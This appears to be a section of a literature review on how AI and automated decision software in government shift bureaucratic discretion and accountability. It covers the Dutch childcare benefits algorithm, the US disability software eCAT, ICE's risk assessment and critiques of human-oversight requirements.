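Putri and Syahrina (2026) compared more kinds of agency in *Automated Decision-Making and the Transformation of Bureaucratic Discretion*, a review of 21 empirical studies published between 2020 and 2025. They found that automation's effect on discretion varied by sector. The loss was greatest in employment services, which sort jobseekers into standard categories. In Poland, staff overrode the system in fewer than 4% of cases. Portuguese employment counsellors kept much more discretion, but their system was immature and relied on data from 2009 and 2010.

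Putri and Syahrina concluded that discretion lasted best in policing, but this rests on one study of AI systems that advise Dutch officials on national security. Those officials insisted that human judgment should override the software. Advising on a security threat is very different from stopping a car on patrol, so the study is weak support for treating the police as a special case. The review also includes the same study among its welfare cases. Egbert and Leese's fieldwork is better evidence about patrols.

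The review also raises a problem for the first finding. Putri and Syahrina placed four of their five sectors at screen level: welfare, general administration, the courts and policing. Discretion shrank in welfare and continued in policing, while automation mostly supported it in administration and the courts. If agencies of the same form can respond so differently, form can't be the whole explanation. The review doesn't directly test Bullock and colleagues' claim, though, because it includes simpler automation as well as AI and classifies each sector by its form after automation. A direct test would require knowing the form an agency had when it adopted AI.

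Two contrasting cases can disprove the claim that AI always removes discretion, for example if patrol officers remain free to ignore its forecasts. A nonmonotonic pattern is harder to show because it takes at least three points to reveal a change in direction, as with the three agencies in the invented example. More points could come from different tasks within one agency or from the same agency at different times. But auditing and policing alone cannot establish the pattern for public agencies in general, so much of the support has to come from theory.

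The cause of any difference in discretion between auditing and policing is hard to identify, because the two also differ in their laws, their supervision and the kind of AI they use, as well as in bureaucratic form. AI and central control also influence each other, since an agency that already wants central control may buy AI to achieve it.

The claim about acceleration needs a comparison with what would have happened without AI. The Dutch student grants agency reached system level with ordinary software, so an agency that moves toward system level after adopting AI might have done so anyway. The Philadelphia experiment suggests a better test, in which researchers could give similar offices the same AI system under different rules, then record how often officials depart from its advice and whether the offices start to reorganise around it.

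## What the shift means for accountability and public servants

Bullock and colleagues' two findings are about how much discretion officials have and how agencies change form. They don't establish whether citizens are better or worse off when discretion moves to system designers. Lawyers, philosophers and other scholars of public administration have addressed that question, as have Young and Bullock in later articles.

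### Reasons, exceptions and repeated mistakes

Suppose a town refuses a mother's claim for help with childcare costs because her working hours change from week to week. If an official made the decision, she can ask why, and the official might look at a few months of payslips and make an exception. If software made it, the clerk at the counter can see the refusal but can't change it and may not know the reason. The person who chose how the software treats irregular hours has never heard of her and may not work for the town. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* warns that cities hand value-laden decisions to outside developers when they treat AI as a purchase rather than as policymaking.

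With machine learning, the designer may not know the reason either. Engstrom (2024), in *The Automated State*, lists this "black box" opacity among the worries that a growing number of critics have about government AI.

Mistakes also spread further, because software repeats an error in every similar claim, whereas an official who misunderstands irregular hours harms only the people in one caseload. The Dutch tax administration used an algorithm to select childcare benefit applications for fraud checks, and until 2018 the parents' nationality was one of its indicators. The Dutch data protection authority concluded in 2020 that using nationality this way was unnecessary, discriminatory and unlawful, as Brom (2021) reports. A prejudiced inspector could also have singled out foreign parents, but only in the files that inspector handled.

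Bell (2021), in *Replacing Bureaucrats with Automated Sorcerers?*, says that AI could in theory reduce the inconsistency that comes from low-level officials' discretion. Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to correct, because deleting one faulty indicator corrects every later decision. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and officials who no longer handle ordinary cases are badly placed to do so.

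### Harm that nobody intends

Young, Johannes Himmelreich, Bullock and Kyoung-Cheol Kim considered the worst outcomes in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Evil* (2021). They took the term "administrative evil" from the book *Unmasking Administrative Evil*, which is about how ordinary people can do terrible things in their normal professional roles, including taking part in genocide, without realizing they are doing wrong. Some believe they are doing good.

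Bullock had read the book and suggested in 2019 that it applied to AI in government, according to an interview with Young in Leiden University's *Matt Young wins Camilla Stivers Award* (2022). The four authors connected the book with agency theory, which studies what happens when one party acts for another who can't fully observe or control it. The Dutch benefits case suggests how this could cause harm that nobody intended. An analyst might include nationality because it seems to predict fraud. An inspector then investigates the parents on the list, and a manager reports how many frauds the inspectors found. Each of them does a normal job and sees only part of the result.

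Young's main conclusion was that government use of AI "could, and will" create new harms and make existing ones worse. He also called AI a tool whose outputs depend on what people ask of it and train it on, so he put much of the blame on the institutions that use it. The article is theoretical, so it gives agencies reasons to look for such harms but doesn't show how common they are.

*Obeying Nobody* (2026) treats administrative evil as the ordinary moral condition of modern administration, where procedure replaces judgment. If that is right, AI makes an old problem worse, and putting officials back in charge wouldn't solve it. The Dutch official who reduced a girl's grant because she could sew her own clothes probably saw nothing wrong in doing so.

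Bullock returned to the subject with Hsini Huang and Kim in *Machine Intelligence, Bureaucracy, and Human Control* (2022), which concerns human control of bureaucracies that rely on intelligent machines. That control is weak if nobody can tell which person is responsible for a decision. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) calls arrangements in which responsibility is lost this way "ethics sinks". It attributes them to choices in the design of the technology and the agency, and so considers them avoidable. Its conditions for using AI include clear lines of human accountability and staff who can check that the system works properly.

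### A questionnaire that may act as a rule

Responsibility can become unclear even where an official decides every case. In the United States, the Social Security Administration requires examiners to use the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) when they make initial decisions on disability claims. Talbert (2026) argues in *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* that such software can work as a binding rule that the agency made without telling the public.

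As Talbert describes it, eCAT is a questionnaire rather than a system that learns from data. When someone applies for disability benefits, the examiner goes through the five steps of the decision on a series of screens, filling in the required fields and picking from the options on each screen. The software then produces a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision. If the applicant appeals, this document is a key part of the record that administrative law judges and federal courts review. The SSA's Insight software, by contrast, checks a decision that somebody has already written.

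A regulation sets the five steps, and eCAT doesn't alter them. But the law may allow an examiner to reason through a step in more than one way, for example by weighing the evidence differently. If eCAT's screens don't allow for one of these ways, the examiner will probably use another, and the explanation won't mention the missing argument. A judge who reads the explanation can't tell whether the examiner rejected the argument or never had a chance to make it, and the worker can't challenge a justification that nobody asked the examiner to give.

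Talbert's main evidence is a change the SSA made in version 9.0 of the software, which stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a decision. Rules of this type combine a claimant's remaining capacity for work with facts such as age and education, and a rule directs a decision when it settles the claim by itself. The SSA changed the software but not the regulation. The word "inadvertently" weakens the example because it suggests that examiners had been using the rule by mistake, in which case the SSA removed an error rather than a lawful line of reasoning.

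The legal argument is stronger. US agencies must usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments before they adopt anything binding. In judging whether something is binding, courts consider whether it constrains officials in practice, whatever the agency calls it. Rules about an agency's own organisation or procedure are exempt, so the SSA could argue that eCAT qualifies because it only organises the examiners' work. Talbert replies that the constraint is set before anyone opens a case, that it applies to all cases alike and that the examiner cannot adjust it.

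Talbert would apply the public notice requirement only if a system meets three conditions together:

- Officials must use it for decisions about benefits, liberty or other legally protected interests.
- Its design limits lawful lines of reasoning across cases.
- What it produces becomes part of the official record that courts review.

A new screen layout would not meet them. If a system does meet them, the agency should disclose how the software adds or removes options, and consider public consultation before changing it substantially. Talbert doesn't ask agencies to publish source code.

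In a second example, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) removed "release" from the recommendations its risk assessment could make in detention cases. One study estimated that this halved releases. Talbert admits that the ICE case is analytically stronger, because the agency eliminated an outcome and not just a way of reaching one. Nobody has produced a similar estimate for eCAT, and Talbert cites no court that has accepted the argument. Appeals also give claimants some protection, since the judge may consider what the examiner left out, but people who accept the first refusal don't get that chance.

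### Indifferent officials or better-informed ones

Talbert and the theorists of system-level bureaucracy both look for an AI system's values in its designers' choices. Vredenburgh (2023), in *AI and bureaucratic discretion*, argues that AI in public administration often resembles an indifferent street-level official more than a policymaker or a neutral tool. Vredenburgh worries that AI can make a whole agency's moral outlook uniform.

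In an ordinary benefits office, some officials worry most about fraud and others go out of their way to help. A claimant who meets an unsympathetic official may do better with a colleague, and the two officials may argue about the case. Software that treats every claim alike removes both possibilities. It would also have ended the practice of giving girls smaller grants, unless a designer had written it into the program. Variety among officials is therefore most valuable where other checks already restrain the prejudiced ones.

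Goldsmith and Yang (2024) are much more hopeful in *Expanding Discretion and Accountability in the Context of AI*, a Harvard paper on city government. They call the fear that automation will diminish human discretion "understandable but imprecise". Agencies have traditionally treated discretion and accountability as a trade-off, in which officials with more freedom are harder to supervise. Goldsmith and Yang think AI could increase both. A building inspector could use it to find the passage in a long regulation that applies to an unusual house. A supervisor could use it to check whether the inspector gives similar owners similar fines, and would then have less need to restrict the inspector with detailed rules beforehand. They present this as a possibility and offer no measurements.

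One difficulty with this is that supervisors can change what officers do just by watching them. Goldsmith and Yang's later *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* describes Brazil's Environmental Military Police, whose commanders can follow patrols and review their work through data systems. Officers reported that the dashboards led them to favour what the system measured, such as patrol frequency, over their own judgment.

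The later paper uses cases to support its argument that AI redistributes discretion. In Valencia, Spain, software called SALER checks public purchasing for financial irregularities. Civil servants decide what to do about each alert and help IT staff improve the indicators, though inspectors found the model hard to interpret and were unsure who was responsible. Danish job counsellors discuss borderline clients together instead of simply following a score for the risk of long-term unemployment, but the scores encouraged them to concentrate on "easier" clients. Goldsmith and Yang chose these cases as illustrations and acknowledge that some of their examples involve simple automation rather than AI.

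The most useful case is Mölndal, Sweden, which automated routine checks on applications for social assistance. Caseworkers helped the developers design and adjust the rules, and they kept the final decision where a case required professional judgment. People who meet claimants therefore kept some of the discretion that system designers would otherwise have had. Involving caseworkers in the design also partly answers Vredenburgh, because those who disagree about how to treat people can argue about the rules before the software applies them to everyone.

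### Whether human review works

Governments usually respond to these worries by requiring a person to review what the software produces. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that take this approach. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, but an agency can avoid the restriction by having someone approve each decision without really considering it. Fourteen emphasise officials' discretion to override the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement but don't define it precisely.

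Green found little evidence that any of this works. London police believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. US judges often depart from risk scores, but typically in harmful ways, by detaining people the tool recommended releasing and by treating Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its result can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Training reduces this excessive trust but doesn't eliminate it. A basic difficulty is that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than officials do, then ask the same officials to find the algorithms' errors.

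Human review can also shift blame onto frontline staff. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the leaders who bought and used it bore more of the responsibility.

Rik Peeters reached a less discouraging conclusion in *The agency of algorithms* (2020), a literature review in the same special issue as Bullock and colleagues' article. *Experts advocate responsible and transparent use of algorithms in government* (2020), a press summary of the issue, reports his finding that people are rarely fully "out of the loop". Systems give them varying degrees of oversight and power to override. How people use that control depends on limited time and information, their willingness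 to accept an answer that seems good enough, and the coping habits of frontline work. Lipsky described much the same pressures in 1969, so an overworked official may treat an algorithm's advice as one more shortcut. Peeters recommends training officials to understand the algorithms they supervise.

Some evidence favours combining people and machines. The Public Management Research Association's *Beryl Radin Award* page describes an article on how AI and public managers' judgment together produce better decisions than either alone. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Human review can evidently work in some settings, but an agency shouldn't assume it will work in its own.

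Most of Green's evidence is about whether people improve an algorithm's accuracy, which is only part of what a reviewer might do. The mother with irregular hours needs an official with the authority to look at her payslips, not one who predicts better than the software. The preprint *Artificial Intelligence, Bureaucratic Discretion, and Democratic Administration* proposes a "centaur" model for this reason, in which AI supports officials without displacing them and citizens can still get an explanation and appeal. Even so, a reviewer who sees only the finished record can't consider an argument that the software kept out of it.

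Green's alternative deals with that problem better because it starts before the agency adopts the system. The agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight will work. The public would then review the justification, and the agency couldn't use the algorithm without approval. Citizens may not demand this procedure while a system seems to run well. In a survey experiment, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that efficiency gains raised people's trust but lowered their sense of control.

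US federal policy has moved in the other direction. In April 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to speed up their use of AI and remove barriers to it. A year later, the government's inventory listed 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 were in operation or on trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable*. The total doesn't show how many of these uses affect decisions about individuals, where Green's procedure would matter most.
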